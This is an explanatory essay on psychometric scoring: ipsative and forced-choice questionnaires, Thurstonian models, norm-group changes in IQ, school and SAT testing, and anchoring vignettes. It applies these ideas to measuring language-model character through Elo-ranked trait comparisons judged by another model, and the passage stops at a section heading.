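An ipsative score depends on which traits the questionnaire covers, much as a comparative score depends on which models are in the pool. Clemans's invented data cover ten students and four measures, and all the students are equal on the fourth. With the other three measures on a common scale, the first student has 65 on the qualifying examination and the tenth has 50. After Clemans adjusts all four measures so that each student's scores total 100, the first student's examination score is 29.5 and the tenth's is 29.2. If he leaves out the fourth measure, the tenth student is ahead, with 39.0 to the first student's 34.3.

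The fourth measure doesn't distinguish between the students, but including it changes their order on the examination. It also becomes the most variable of the four ipsative scores. The stronger a student is on the other measures, the lower their ipsative score on this one. The order of each student's own scores stays the same, so ipsative scores are defensible for purposes such as career counseling.

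### The defense of ipsative scores

Saville and Willson (1991) and Baron (1996) argued that the problem mostly disappears in questionnaires with around 30 traits. Baron reasoned that if the traits are fairly independent, few people score high or low on nearly all of them, so subtracting each person's average from their scores changes little.

This can be checked with a simple calculation. Suppose an ipsative score is a person's true level minus her average over k traits, with no error of measurement, and every pair of traits correlates at r. Across people, the ipsative score then has a correlation with the true level of

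√((k − 1)(1 − r) / k)

| Number of traits | Unrelated traits | Traits that correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Baron was right about unrelated traits. But if the traits correlate at 0.3, going from 16 to 30 traits barely raises the correlation between ipsative and normative scores, and no number of traits can raise it above 0.84. Many questionnaires measure positively correlated traits, especially those in which every trait is one employers want.

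Most tests also measure far fewer than 30 traits. Schulte and colleagues note that popular theories of personality, such as the Big Five, do too, and that adding traits just to improve the scoring makes a theory needlessly complicated. In 1994, Cornwell and Dunlap replied to Saville and Willson that the scoring produces the contrasts that appear in analyses of ipsative scores.

A better argument for ipsative scores is that they sometimes predict well. In a study that Clemans reports, R. D. Talbott found that a forced-choice questionnaire predicted eight of ten criteria better than rating scales that a colleague had designed for the same traits. Clemans's proofs concern what happens when ipsative scoring removes information from good absolute scores, but in practice the absolute scores may be poor to begin with. De Vries, in *The agreement between ipsative and normative questionnaires using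 compositional data analysis techniques*, adds that clinicians have kept using such questionnaires to their satisfaction, despite heavy criticism from methodologists.

### The Thurstonian item response model

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, proposed scoring a choice between statements as a choice, rather than treating it as a rating as classical scoring does. Their model builds on Thurstone's 1927 account of judgment.

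First, each statement has a hidden utility for each respondent, meaning how well it seems to her to describe her. For statement i, which measures trait a, the utility is

t_i = μ_i + λ_i η_a + ε_i

where μ_i is the statement's average utility across people, η_a is the respondent's level of the trait, and ε_i is random variation with variance ψ_i². The loading λ_i is how strongly the utility rises with the trait. It is positive for "I keep my paperwork in order" as a measure of conscientiousness and negative for "I struggle to organize my paperwork". Psychologists call the first statement positively keyed and the second negatively keyed.

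Next, the respondent prefers statement i to statement k if t_i is larger than t_k, so only the difference matters. If k measures trait b, the probability that she prefers i is

P(i over k) = Φ((−γ + λ_i η_a − λ_k η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped function that turns a difference of zero into 50% and larger differences into probabilities nearer 100%. The threshold γ equals μ_k − μ_i, so it measures how far people in general lean towards the second statement.

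Now suppose a respondent's levels of both traits rise by the same amount c. The top of the fraction changes by c(λ_i − λ_k). If the loadings are equal, nothing changes and the choice carries no information about her overall level. If the loadings differ, it carries some, and if they have opposite signs, it carries much more. Ana and Ben's levels of sociability and carefulness show how this works:

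| Loadings of the two statements | Ana (9 and 8) | Ben (4 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |
| 1 and −1 | 9 + 8 = 17 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

With equal loadings, no threshold can separate Ana from Ben. With opposite loadings and a threshold of 12, the difference is 5 for Ana and −5 for Ben, so she will probably choose the sociable statement and he will probably choose the careless one. With a threshold of 0, both differences would be well above zero, and both people would probably choose the sociable statement. A good questionnaire therefore needs varied thresholds too.

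To apply the model, an analyst breaks each ranking into pairwise choices. A full ranking of four statements gives six choices. If the respondent picks only the most and least apt statements, there are five, because the order of the middle two is unknown. Software estimates the loadings and thresholds from the pattern of choices across many respondents and then finds the most probable trait levels for each person.

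The equation for the choice no longer contains the utilities. Brown recalls in her doctoral thesis that she removed them because they seemed to serve no purpose in assessing individuals, and that Maydeu-Olivares told her the result was too simplistic and would not work.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares call the recovered trait levels "absolute", but only to distinguish them from ipsative scores. Their model sets each trait's population mean to zero and variance to one, so the scores are still norm-referenced.

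### How well the model recovers trait levels

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested the model on simulated respondents, whose true levels they knew. Their samples had 1,000 respondents, and their questionnaires had 12 or 24 statements for each of two traits, or 12 for each of five. In half the designs, every statement was positively keyed. In the rest, about half the comparisons were between statements with opposite keys. The estimated levels correlated with the true ones as follows:

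| Design | All positively keyed | Mixed keys |
|---|---|---|
| Two traits that correlate at 0.5, in pairs | about 0.35 | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Two unrelated traits, in pairs | about 0.6 | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Five traits, in pairs | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Five traits, in blocks of three | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Five traits, in blocks of four | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Doubling the number of statements did little to improve recovery for the two-trait questionnaires with only positive keys, for the same reason that more votes cannot reveal a shift shared by all models. Differing loadings make recovery possible in principle, but opposite keys contribute much more. The loadings in these simulations ranged from 0.65 to 0.95. Two loadings drawn at random from that range differ by only 0.1 on average, while reversing the sign of one raises the average difference to 1.6.

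Analysts may not notice poor recovery of trait scores, because the usual estimate of reliability can be too high. For the positively keyed questionnaire with blocks of four, the estimate was 0.91, but the true reliability was about 0.75.

Positive and negative statements also have to appear together in the same block. Hontangas, Leenen and colleagues (2016), in *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests*, simulated 5,000 respondents with four traits and estimated the trait levels with a related item response model. When all the statements were positive, the estimates correlated at 0.74 with the true levels. When half of the blocks contained only negative statements, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.75. When a third of the blocks contained both kinds, it rose to 0.91. The correlation for classical scores also rose, from 0.67 to 0.80, so better questionnaire design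 helped more than better scoring did.

### Results from real questionnaires

In their 2012 paper, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares applied the model to the CCSQ. Under classical scoring, respondents' averages over the 16 traits all fell between −0.13 and 0.12 standard deviations. Under the new scoring they ranged from −1.22 to 1.03, nearly as widely as in the ratings, so a respondent could again score low on most traits. The average correlation between traits rose from −0.07 to 0.12. No trait still had a significant negative correlation with the call-center bonus.

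The ranking of people improved much less. For the typical trait, the correlation between forced-choice scores and ratings rose only from 0.68 to 0.70. Respondents had also rated the statements in each block just before choosing between them, which may have made the two sets of answers more alike. All the CCSQ's statements are positively keyed, which the 2011 simulations had already shown to be a poor design. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's conclusion that the problem "has been effectively solved" was therefore too strong.

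According to Schulte and colleagues, simulations by Bürkner and colleagues in 2019 showed that the model was too imprecise in every practically relevant condition with five or fewer traits, and was especially poor when all statements were keyed in the same direction. It did well with 30 traits, but those simulations used the same high loadings, from 0.65 to 0.95. Schulte and colleagues then tried other numbers of traits, smaller samples and loadings from the NEO-PI-R, a widely used personality questionnaire. Both the classical scores and the model's scores were too unreliable in most conditions that resembled real testing. When all statements were keyed in the same direction, the model's scores remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits.

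Frick, Brown and Wetzel (2021) were more positive in *Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates From Multidimensional Forced-Choice Data*. They simulated questionnaires with 5 or 15 traits and varied the correlations between traits, the block size and the share of comparisons between oppositely keyed statements. When some blocks contained opposite keys, the model's scores were normative, unlike the classical scores. Even a few such blocks prevented a marked loss of precision, though ratings remained more precise. These findings are compatible with those of Schulte and colleagues, who studied questionnaires without opposite keys. Frick and colleagues also gave the model the true loadings and thresholds, which a real analyst would have to estimate.

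Comparisons with outside measures are mixed. Schulte and colleagues describe one study in which the average correlation with job performance was 0.38 for classical scores and 0.00 for the model's scores from the same questionnaire. Other studies found that the two methods did about equally well or that the model did slightly better. In Frick and colleagues' own experiment, forced-choice answers predicted outside criteria no better than true-or-false answers, and they agreed less well with other measures of the same traits. Those measures used rating scales, however, which may have favored the true-or-false format.

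### The conflict with preventing faking

Opposite keys help recover trait levels, but they may also make it easy to pick the flattering answer, which forced choice was supposed to prevent. A job applicant who must choose between "I keep my paperwork in order" and a statement about often losing her temper will know which to pick. Schulte and colleagues point out that if most applicants pick the flattering statement, the employer learns little about any of them from that block. The simulations assumed honest answers, so they overstate how well opposite keys would work in hiring.

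The loss may be tolerable, because Frick and colleagues cite two studies in which questionnaires with mixed keys were still harder to fake than rating scales, at least in group averages. But *It's All Relative* (Chawota, 2026) found the same conflict in more recent work. Item response scoring fully removed ipsativity only when some blocks contained unequally desirable statements. More ipsative scores were less valid measures of the traits, but faking raised them less.

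One reason for the conflict is that faking often works like a common shift. An applicant who exaggerates all her good qualities equally makes the same choices as she would if she answered honestly, so her scores don't change. Her scores also wouldn't change if she really had more of every good quality by an equal amount. A questionnaire that removes the effect of this kind of faking therefore also removes the real difference, unless there is some other way to tell the two apart.

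### Fixed totals in comparisons between models

The scores can be arranged in a table with one row per respondent and one column per trait. In a classical forced-choice questionnaire, every row has a fixed total. Forced-choice tests for language models have the same problem, as do other tests that rank traits within one model. When researchers instead compare models on one trait at a time and center the scores, as leaderboards do, every column has a fixed total.

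| | Traits ranked within a respondent | Models ranked on a trait |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | One respondent's scores across traits | One trait's scores across models |
| What the choices can show | Which of the respondent's traits are stronger | Which models have more of the trait |
| What they cannot show | Whether the respondent is high on everything | Whether all the models are high on the trait |
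| What must correlate negatively on average | Traits, across respondents | Models, across traits |

Some problems with ipsative scores do not affect comparative trait scores. A high warmth score does not force down a model's honesty score. Subtracting the pool's average warmth from every model's score also leaves the correlation between warmth and an outside measure, such as how long users stay in a conversation, unchanged, because the same number comes off each score. But if an analyst combines scores from pools with different averages, she has subtracted different amounts from different models, and the correlations may change.

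The same negative correlations also appear in comparisons of language models. Suppose a researcher scores five models on many traits, subtracts the five models' average on each trait, and correlates the models' profiles to see which have similar characters. If the adjusted scores are equally spread out for every model, the average correlation between profiles must be −0.25. She might conclude that the models have contrasting characters even if their responses are nearly identical.

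Adding a model to the pool shifts all the old models' centered scores equally if the Bradley-Terry model holds, but adding a trait to a questionnaire changes each respondent's other scores by an amount that depends on her level of the new trait. A new trait can therefore reorder respondents even if every choice perfectly follows their true trait levels, as in Clemans's example of the ten students.

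Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's remedy does not work for ordinary comparisons between models. When a judge decides which of two replies is warmer, warmth counts equally for both, so the loadings are the same and an equal rise in both models' warmth does not change the result. Some prompts give more scope for warmth than others, but this does not make the loadings differ, because both models answer the same prompt. The equivalent of an oppositely keyed pair would be to ask whether one reply is warmer than the other is cold, which few judges could answer consistently.

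A score can also be relative both to a person's other traits and to other people. Test publishers routinely standardize ipsative scores against a sample of other people, and a researcher could do the same with traits ranked within each of several language models. A high score for warmth would then mean that warmth ranks higher among this model's traits than it does among other models' traits. The model could still be the least warm of the group if its other traits were even weaker.

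## Records from human testing: what happens when the norm group changes

Intelligence tests and school examinations have changed their norm groups many times. A norm group is the sample of people whose results are used to interpret everyone else's scores. These changes were not experiments, so the effects of each have more than one possible explanation, but some of the effects were large.

The psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished norm-referenced from criterion-referenced measurement in 1963. In *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD), W. James Popham traces the idea to the Second World War, when Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees with methods that mainly compared them with one another. Such a comparison can identify the best trainee in a class without showing whether that trainee is fit to fly.

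In 1969 Popham and T. R. Husek worked out what the distinction meant for building tests. A norm-referenced test needs people's scores to differ, so its makers drop questions that everyone answers correctly. The makers of a criterion-referenced test keep such a question if it covers something that matters. A comparative test can therefore leave out a characteristic because everyone shares it. A prompt that led every language model to flatter the user would likewise be useless for ranking the models, though it would reveal a lot about their tendency to flatter.

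Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, points out that Glaser's article contained two ideas: absolute standards and a detailed specification of what a test covers. The standards have proved harder to defend. Glass (2022), in an essay first published in 1978, examines six ways of setting a pass mark and finds all of them arbitrary. But a count of correct answers has meaning without a pass mark. People need a pass mark only to decide whether the count is high enough.

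### A rise in IQ that new norms hid

To set the norms for an IQ test, a publisher gives it to a representative sample and converts the results so that the sample averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Anyone else's score is then

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

where x is the number of questions the person got right, and m and s are the sample's average and standard deviation. Suppose that a sample from 1947 averages 40 correct answers, a sample from 1972 averages 44, and both have a standard deviation of 7.5. A child with 44 correct answers has an IQ of 108 under the old norms and 100 under the new ones.

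Publishers reset the average score to 100 with each revision of a test, however much people's performance has changed. *Rising Scores on IQ tests* explains that the only way to compare two versions is to have the same people take both.

Publishers had for years given the same people the old and new versions of a test to show that the results correlated. The political scientist James Flynn noticed in their manuals that whenever people took both versions, they scored higher on the older one. Flynn recounts in *Searching for Justice* (1999) that people who averaged 100 on a children's test with norms from 1972 averaged 108 on its predecessor, which had norms from 1947 and 1948. His 1984 analysis of 73 such studies, with 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48, indicated that white Americans had gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year.

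The inference depends on the quality of the norm samples. If the 1940s sample had been unusually weak, people would have scored higher against it even if the population had not changed. The intelligence researcher Arthur Jensen raised this possibility with Flynn and asked for evidence from more complete samples, such as whole cohorts of military recruits, and from tests that had stayed the same between generations.

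Flynn's 1987 study compared IQ gains across 14 nations. The best data came from military recruits who had taken Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. Young men in the Netherlands, Israel and Belgium had gained 18 to 20 IQ points in a generation. Norway had gained at a similar rate until 1968 and then slowed. Each country's scores are relative to its own earlier sample, so the data show how fast each country gained but not which one scored higher.

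Researchers still dispute what the gains mean. Jensen had expected none on Raven's test because he regarded it as an especially pure measure of general intelligence. Flynn doubts that intelligence rose so much. By his figures, a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110 would have been brighter than 75% of her senior pupils in 1952 but only 25% by 1982, and he doubts that Dutch teachers noticed such a change. The gains were also small or absent on subtests close to school subjects, such as arithmetic. Comparing the same people's scores on both tests can therefore show that performance changed, but further evidence is needed to tell whether the trait changed too.

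Researchers also disagree about whether the rise has slowed, as shown by two meta-analyses summarized in Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*. Trahan and colleagues (2014) estimated a gain of 2.93 points per decade and found no sign of slowing. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) used data from nearly four million people and found smaller gains in recent decades.

Old norms can be badly misleading. *The Flynn effect can become embedded in tests* (O'Keefe and Rodgers, 2020) estimates that with norms from 1970, today's average would be about a standard deviation above the original one. Errors matter most near a cut-off. An IQ below 70 has long been one of the usual requirements for a diagnosis of intellectual disability. With up-to-date norms and a normal distribution, about 2.3% of people score below 70. If the norms are so old that the average has reached 108, only about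 0.6% do. About three quarters of the people who would have met this requirement no longer do, although their abilities are the same.

### Fifty states above average

In the 1980s, West Virginia's third graders scored at the 65th percentile on a national achievement test, even though the state had one of the worst educational records in the country. John Jacob Cannell, a physician who ran a small campaign group there, wondered which states could be below average if West Virginia was above it, so his group asked all fifty. Cannell (1987) reports in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* that every state was above the publishers' norms for elementary schools, as were 82% of the 3,503 districts for which he had results.

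His methods were rough. In eighteen states he relied mostly on telephone calls to the largest districts. He counted Mississippi as above the norm because its average was 50.1 on a scale where the norm was 50, although two of the three grades tested were below 50. But the pattern was real, and Education Week (1988) reported that a study by a southern education board had corroborated it.

Such a result is possible because the tests compared pupils with an earlier norm group. Test companies told Education Week (1987) that they usually replaced their norms every five to seven years. If pupils improve in the meantime, most of them can score above the old average.

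The publishers said this had happened. According to Education Week (1988), a study by one of them, CTB/McGraw-Hill, found that scores on its California Achievement Test rose by about 10 percentile points in both reading and mathematics between 1978 and 1985. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. However, the rise could have come from better test preparation as well as from better reading and arithmetic.

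Cannell thought the norms had been too low from the start. Arkansas and Oklahoma scored around the 60th percentile on the Metropolitan Achievement Test only a year after its publisher had collected the norms, which left little time for them to go out of date. He argued that the norm groups included more children in special education than the states tested, and that the norm groups had received no special preparation. Teachers, meanwhile, were using the same questions year after year and building them into their lessons. When Washington, D.C., replaced a seventeen-year-old test with a five-year-old one, its elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. The switch brought in unfamiliar questions and newer norms at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how much each contributed.

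Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, separated the two in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. The district had changed tests after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again, to 840 third graders in 36 schools. They expressed the results in school grades and months, so that 4.3 is the typical level of a pupil three months into fourth grade. The national median for these third graders was 3.7. In mathematics, the median schools scored as follows:

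| Test | Year | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, in its last year of use | 1986 | 4.25 |
| New test, in its first year | 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test given again, with its old norms | 1990 | 3.83 |
| Old test given again, with newer norms | 1990 | 3.7 |

On the old test, the district's results were about four months worse in 1990 than in 1986, although its own results suggested that the schools had slipped in 1987 and recovered by 1990. Updating the old test's norms lowered its results by only a month or two. After that update, the two tests still differed by six months, which Koretz and colleagues attribute mainly to preparation for the particular test in use.

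Lack of effort on a test without consequences could also have lowered the 1990 results. To check this, the researchers gave other pupils a second form of the district's current test, and these pupils did almost as well on it as on the official one. In reading, however, the 1990 gap between the two tests was close to zero. The study covers one grade in one district, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed to the national pattern that Cannell found.

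The role of pressure on schools is also disputed. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps finds no evidence in Cannell's data that high stakes inflated scores, and argues that low-stakes tests showed more inflation. The Los Angeles Times article *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges* describes Cannell's follow-up survey, in which only Louisiana and Arizona did not report inflated scores. Both had recently changed tests, which again fits either explanation.

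Test publishers now update norms fairly regularly. For instance, Behavioral Research and Teaching's *easyCBM 2020 2025 Norms Comparison* (2025) accompanies a set of school tests that gets new norms every five years. New norms can also make pupils look better. WestEd, an education research organization, notes that many publishers have issued norms based on pupils tested after the COVID-19 pandemic. Where those pupils read less well than earlier pupils, a child whose reading hasn't changed gets a higher percentile.

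### The SAT before and after 1995

The SAT, an American college entrance exam, has used both a scale that was reset at every sitting and a fixed scale. From 1926 to 1939, its makers set the average to 500 and the standard deviation to 100 each time they gave the test. Dorans (2002), in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions*, explains that scores from different years were therefore not comparable. This mattered little while there was one sitting a year. But in 1938 candidates could take the test in April or June, and both groups were given an average of 500 although they weren't equally able. Anyone who sat with the stronger group received a lower score for the same performance.

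The makers then began to tie new editions to old ones through shared questions. The verbal scale stayed fixed from 1941 and the mathematics scale from 1942, so that the averages were free to move:

| Period | Verbal average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| 1941–42 | 501 | 502 |
| 1951–52 | 476 | 494 |
| 1961–62 | 474 | 495 |
| About 1980 | 425 | 470 |
| 1990 | 425 | 475 |

With the earlier method, every figure in this table would have been 500.

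Scores fell partly because different people were taking the test. The 1941 group had about 10,000 candidates, mostly white and from private schools. By 1990, more than a million students from all backgrounds were taking the SAT each year. In the 1970s, a panel investigating the decline attributed most of the fall up to about 1970 to this broader mix, but much less of the later fall. The fixed scale showed that the average candidate was doing worse, but it could not show whether schools were doing worse too.

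By the 1990s the scale had become awkward to use. *S.A.T. To Realign Scores for First Time in Half a Century* (Diegmueller, 1994) reports that many people mistakenly took 500 to be the average. Many also thought that a student with 450 in both subjects was equally good at both, when she was above average in verbal skills and below average in mathematics. On some editions, a perfect verbal paper corresponded to only about 770, but the makers reported it as 800, so leaving out one question of 85 could lower a student's score by 30 or 40 points.

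In 1961, a committee under the statistician Samuel Wilks considered a new reference group and advised against it. The committee argued that any group would eventually lose its meaning and that people who relied on the scores would resent the change. It preferred to freeze the scale and publish more information about how different groups performed.

The College Board, which owns the SAT, introduced new scales in April 1995. It replaced the 1941 norm group with students from the class of 1990 and set their verbal and mathematics averages to about 500. An old verbal score of 420 became 500. Candidates' ranks and percentiles stayed the same, and the Board published tables for converting old scores into new ones. It also kept linking new editions to earlier ones, so the scale did not constantly reset as it had in the 1930s. The College Board (2001) restated earlier averages on the new scale. The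 mathematics average rose from 492 in 1981 to 514 in 2001, while the verbal average rose from 502 to 506.

The historian Diane Ravitch objected that setting both averages to 500 hid the weakness of verbal scores. Donald Stewart, the Board's president, replied that the scale should reflect current students, not those of 1941, according to Education Week (1996). Ravitch was right that the old scale made a relative decline easy to see. But both averages had been about 500 in the early 1940s, so the later 50-point gap showed only that verbal scores had fallen further, not that students were worse at reading than at math in any absolute sense.

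### Telling a harder test from a weaker group

Flynn connected norm groups through people who took both tests, while the SAT's makers used questions that both groups answered. The second method is a form of test equating, which puts scores from different versions of a test on one scale.

Suppose one group takes Form X of a test, and another group takes Form Y a year later. Each form has 40 questions of its own, plus 20 that appear on both. On the 40 questions unique to each form, the first group averages 28 correct and the second averages 24. On its own, the lower average could mean that Form Y is harder or that the second group is weaker.

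The common questions make it possible to distinguish the two. The first group averages 14 of the 20, or 70%. If the second group averages 13, or 65%, it is weaker by 5 percentage points, which amounts to 2 questions out of 40. The remaining 2 questions of the difference must come from Form Y's difficulty, so the analyst adds 2 to every score on Form Y. Other results on the common questions would lead to other corrections:

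| Second group's average on the 20 common questions | Difference due to the weaker group | Difference due to the harder form |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4 |
| 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 |

This simple method assumes that a gap on the common questions implies a proportional gap on the others. Practical methods also adjust for differences in the spread of scores, but they make the same assumption.

### What anchor items must satisfy

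The common questions are anchors, so an error in them affects everyone's score. They must be equally hard for equally able people in both groups. Suppose the second group would have averaged 12 on the common questions, but teachers had seen some of them and coached their pupils, which raised the average to 13. The analyst would conclude that Form Y was 2 questions harder than Form X, when the two were equally hard, and would give everyone who took Form Y 2 undeserved points. So Cannell's complaint about questions that teachers had learned by heart applies to equating as well as to norms.

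Anchors should also cover the same mix of subjects and difficulty as the rest of the test. If all 20 common questions were on algebra and the second group's only disadvantage was a poor algebra teacher, its geometry scores would get the wrong correction. The test also needs enough anchors, because chance has a large effect on results from a handful of questions. Testing specialists often recommend that anchors make up at least a fifth of the test.

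The same questions may work differently in a different setting. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of pupils, showed such a steep fall in reading at ages 9 and 17 that its staff did not believe it. Cannell thought the decline might be real and that the commercial tests had missed it. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick reported in 1990 that changes in the test booklets, including the order and timing of questions, accounted for much of the fall.

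The anchor must also measure the same trait as the scores it connects. In 1940 the SAT's makers placed a mathematics test on a scale by linking it to the verbal test that the same candidates took. Dorans points out that this was not equating, because the conversion depends on who takes the tests. If men do better at mathematics relative to their verbal scores than women do, a link based on men will differ from one based on women. Polite replies would likewise be a poor anchor for a scale of warmth, because the link would depend on which models were in the pool.

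Errors accumulate when each edition is tied only to the one before. If each link has an independent random error of e points, the typical error after n links is

e × √n

so with an error of 2 points per link, it reaches 10 points after 25 links. Biases in a constant direction grow faster, in proportion to n. A bias of only half a point per link adds up to 12.5 points over the same chain, and no single link would look alarming.

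Comparing the two ends of a chain directly can reveal such drift. In *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012) gave a 2005 form again alongside one from 2010 and recalculated the older form's conversion to the SAT scale. Compared with the original conversion, the new one showed at most a moderate upward drift in critical reading and mathematics over the five years.

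### When people choose their own norm group

Questionnaires that ask people to rate themselves can depend on a norm group even though they don't appear to use one. A respondent who rates herself on "I am hard-working" has to decide what counts as hard-working, and the people around her are the obvious standard. If everyone in two countries rated themselves against their own country's average, the two national averages would be equal even if people in one country worked twice as hard.

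Steven Heine and colleagues named this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002). Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning more inclined to put the group's needs before their own, but questionnaires did not show the expected difference. When the researchers asked people to rate themselves against a specified group, the choice of group changed the results and brought out the expected differences. In a further study, people from different cultural backgrounds within one country differed more than people from different countries did, as one would expect if people who live together share a standard.

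The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because experts and respondents can share a mistaken stereotype. Someone who believes that Japanese people are very collectivistic will rate herself lower on collectivism when she compares herself with them, whether or not the belief is true. The comparison within one country is harder to explain by stereotypes, although migrants and their children may differ from the people who stayed behind.

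Gary King and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). Respondents rate themselves and several fictional people, each described in a short passage called an anchoring vignette. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so differences in how respondents rate the fictional people should reflect differences in how they use the scale.

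One of their questions asked how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. A vignette described Moses, who lacks clean water, cannot vote and suffers in silence. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 for no say to 5 for unlimited say, two respondents answer as follows:

| Respondent | Rating of herself | Rating of Moses | Position relative to Moses |
|---|---|---|---|
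| First | 3 | 4 | Below |
| Second | 2 | 1 | Above |

The first respondent rates herself higher than the second does, but she considers herself less powerful than Moses, a fictional person described in a vignette, while the second considers herself more powerful than him. With several vignettes, researchers can place each respondent above, below or level with each fictional person, and then compare these positions across countries.

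In King and colleagues' data, Chinese respondents rated their own political influence higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had governed for about seventy years. The order reversed when each self-rating was compared with the same respondent's ratings of characters in short vignettes. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of one of these characters, Moses.

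The correction works only if respondents apply the same standard to themselves as to the fictional people (response consistency) and all understand the descriptions in the same way (vignette equivalence). Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), using measures of older English people's physical and mental functioning that did not depend on self-ratings. Their main tests rejected both, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. If people judge a stranger's bad memory more harshly than their own, a correction based on vignettes can introduce a new error even as it removes the original one.

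Vignettes have also cast doubt on how much the reference-group effect explains. Differing standards were a popular explanation for why national averages for conscientiousness often fail to match outside evidence. René Mõttus and colleagues (2012) asked people in 21 countries to rate their own conscientiousness and that of 30 fictional people described in vignettes. People rated the vignettes in much the same way everywhere, and correcting for the small differences barely changed the order of the countries. Either standards for conscientiousness are similar around the world, or people judge fictional characters by a different standard from the one they apply to themselves.

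## Experiments that rank traits within one language model

Several research groups have made traits or values compete inside a single language model, much as forced-choice questionnaires do with people. The scores show which traits or values that model prioritizes, but not how its character differs from another model's.

### Trait scores before and after character training

Maiya and colleagues used a test of this kind to find out how training changes an assistant's character. They trained versions of each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt eleven personas, including a loving, a sarcastic and a malicious one. For each persona they wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the desired character. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in that character, and the small model learned to favor those answers over its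 own. The small model then trained on text it had written, including reflections on its character and conversations between two copies of itself.

To score the traits, the researchers drew pairs at random from a list of 144 and told the model to adopt one trait from each pair without revealing which. The model then replied to a message from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and GLM 4.5 Air, this time as the judge, chose which of the two traits the reply showed. Each set of scores comes from 25,000 judgments. That is about 350 per trait but only two or three for each of the 10,296 possible pairs, so most of the evidence about any one pair is indirect.

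Elo's usual method turns such results into scores one comparison at a time. The winner's score rises, and the loser's falls, by

K × (1 − P)

where P is the winner's chance of winning according to the scores beforehand, and K is a constant that sets the size of the steps. With K at 32, a common choice in chess, a win between two equal traits moves 16 points, and a win for a trait that was 400 points behind moves 29. The average over all 144 traits stays the same however the model changes.

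Before training, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable. The average correlation between their trait rankings was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. After training with the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87. The scores also spread much further apart in all three models.

The rise in correlation is good evidence that the same training gives different models similar priorities. But the correlation depends only on the order of each model's traits, so it does not show that the three models became equally loving.

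Maiya and colleagues interpret the wider spread as a sign that the models became more "opinionated", but it could also mean that the models expressed their chosen traits more clearly. Suppose a model picks "gentle" over "arrogant" 90% of the time, but the judge misreads one reply in five. The judge then records a win for "gentle" only 74% of the time, which implies a gap of 182 Elo points instead of 382. If training reduces these misreadings, the measured gap widens even if the model's choices stay the same. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the examples from which the models learned their personas, so it may have found their traits especially easy to recognize. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judging may be circular and recommend checks with human raters and other judges.

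### Falling traits and rising rivals

Maiya and colleagues report that training boosted the desired traits and suppressed opposing ones. The constitutions listed only desired behavior, so they took the suppression as a sign that the models had learned the spirit of the constitution as well as its letter. But the average score is fixed, so some traits' scores have to fall whenever others rise. Suppose training makes 24 of the 144 traits 300 points more attractive to a model and leaves the other 120 unchanged. Keeping the average fixed takes 50 points off every score, so the 24 traits each gain 250 points and the other 120, including "arrogant", each lose 50.

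The actual results are more informative, because the traits that fell furthest were mostly ones that conflict with the constitution. With the loving and humanity-minded constitutions, arrogance fell even relative to traits that neither constitution concerns. The models may have become less inclined to arrogance, or their inclination to it may have stayed the same while they became more inclined to nearly everything else. The first explanation is more plausible, but the scores are not enough to confirm it. Part of the fall may also come from the wider spread of scores, which lowers the score of every trait that started below the average.

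A high score also means only that a model tends to adopt a trait when a prompt offers it, which doesn't happen in ordinary conversation. Another test by Maiya and colleagues is closer to what a user would see. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts replies into categories, to match each reply to one of the eleven personas. They then had a model without character training write the first reply in a conversation and a character-trained model continue it. On a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, the classifier scored 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma, so the personas were easy to recognize even when the model wasn't given two traits to choose from. But the classifier had no category for an ordinary assistant, so this result also depends partly on the list of personas.

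### Values in dilemmas

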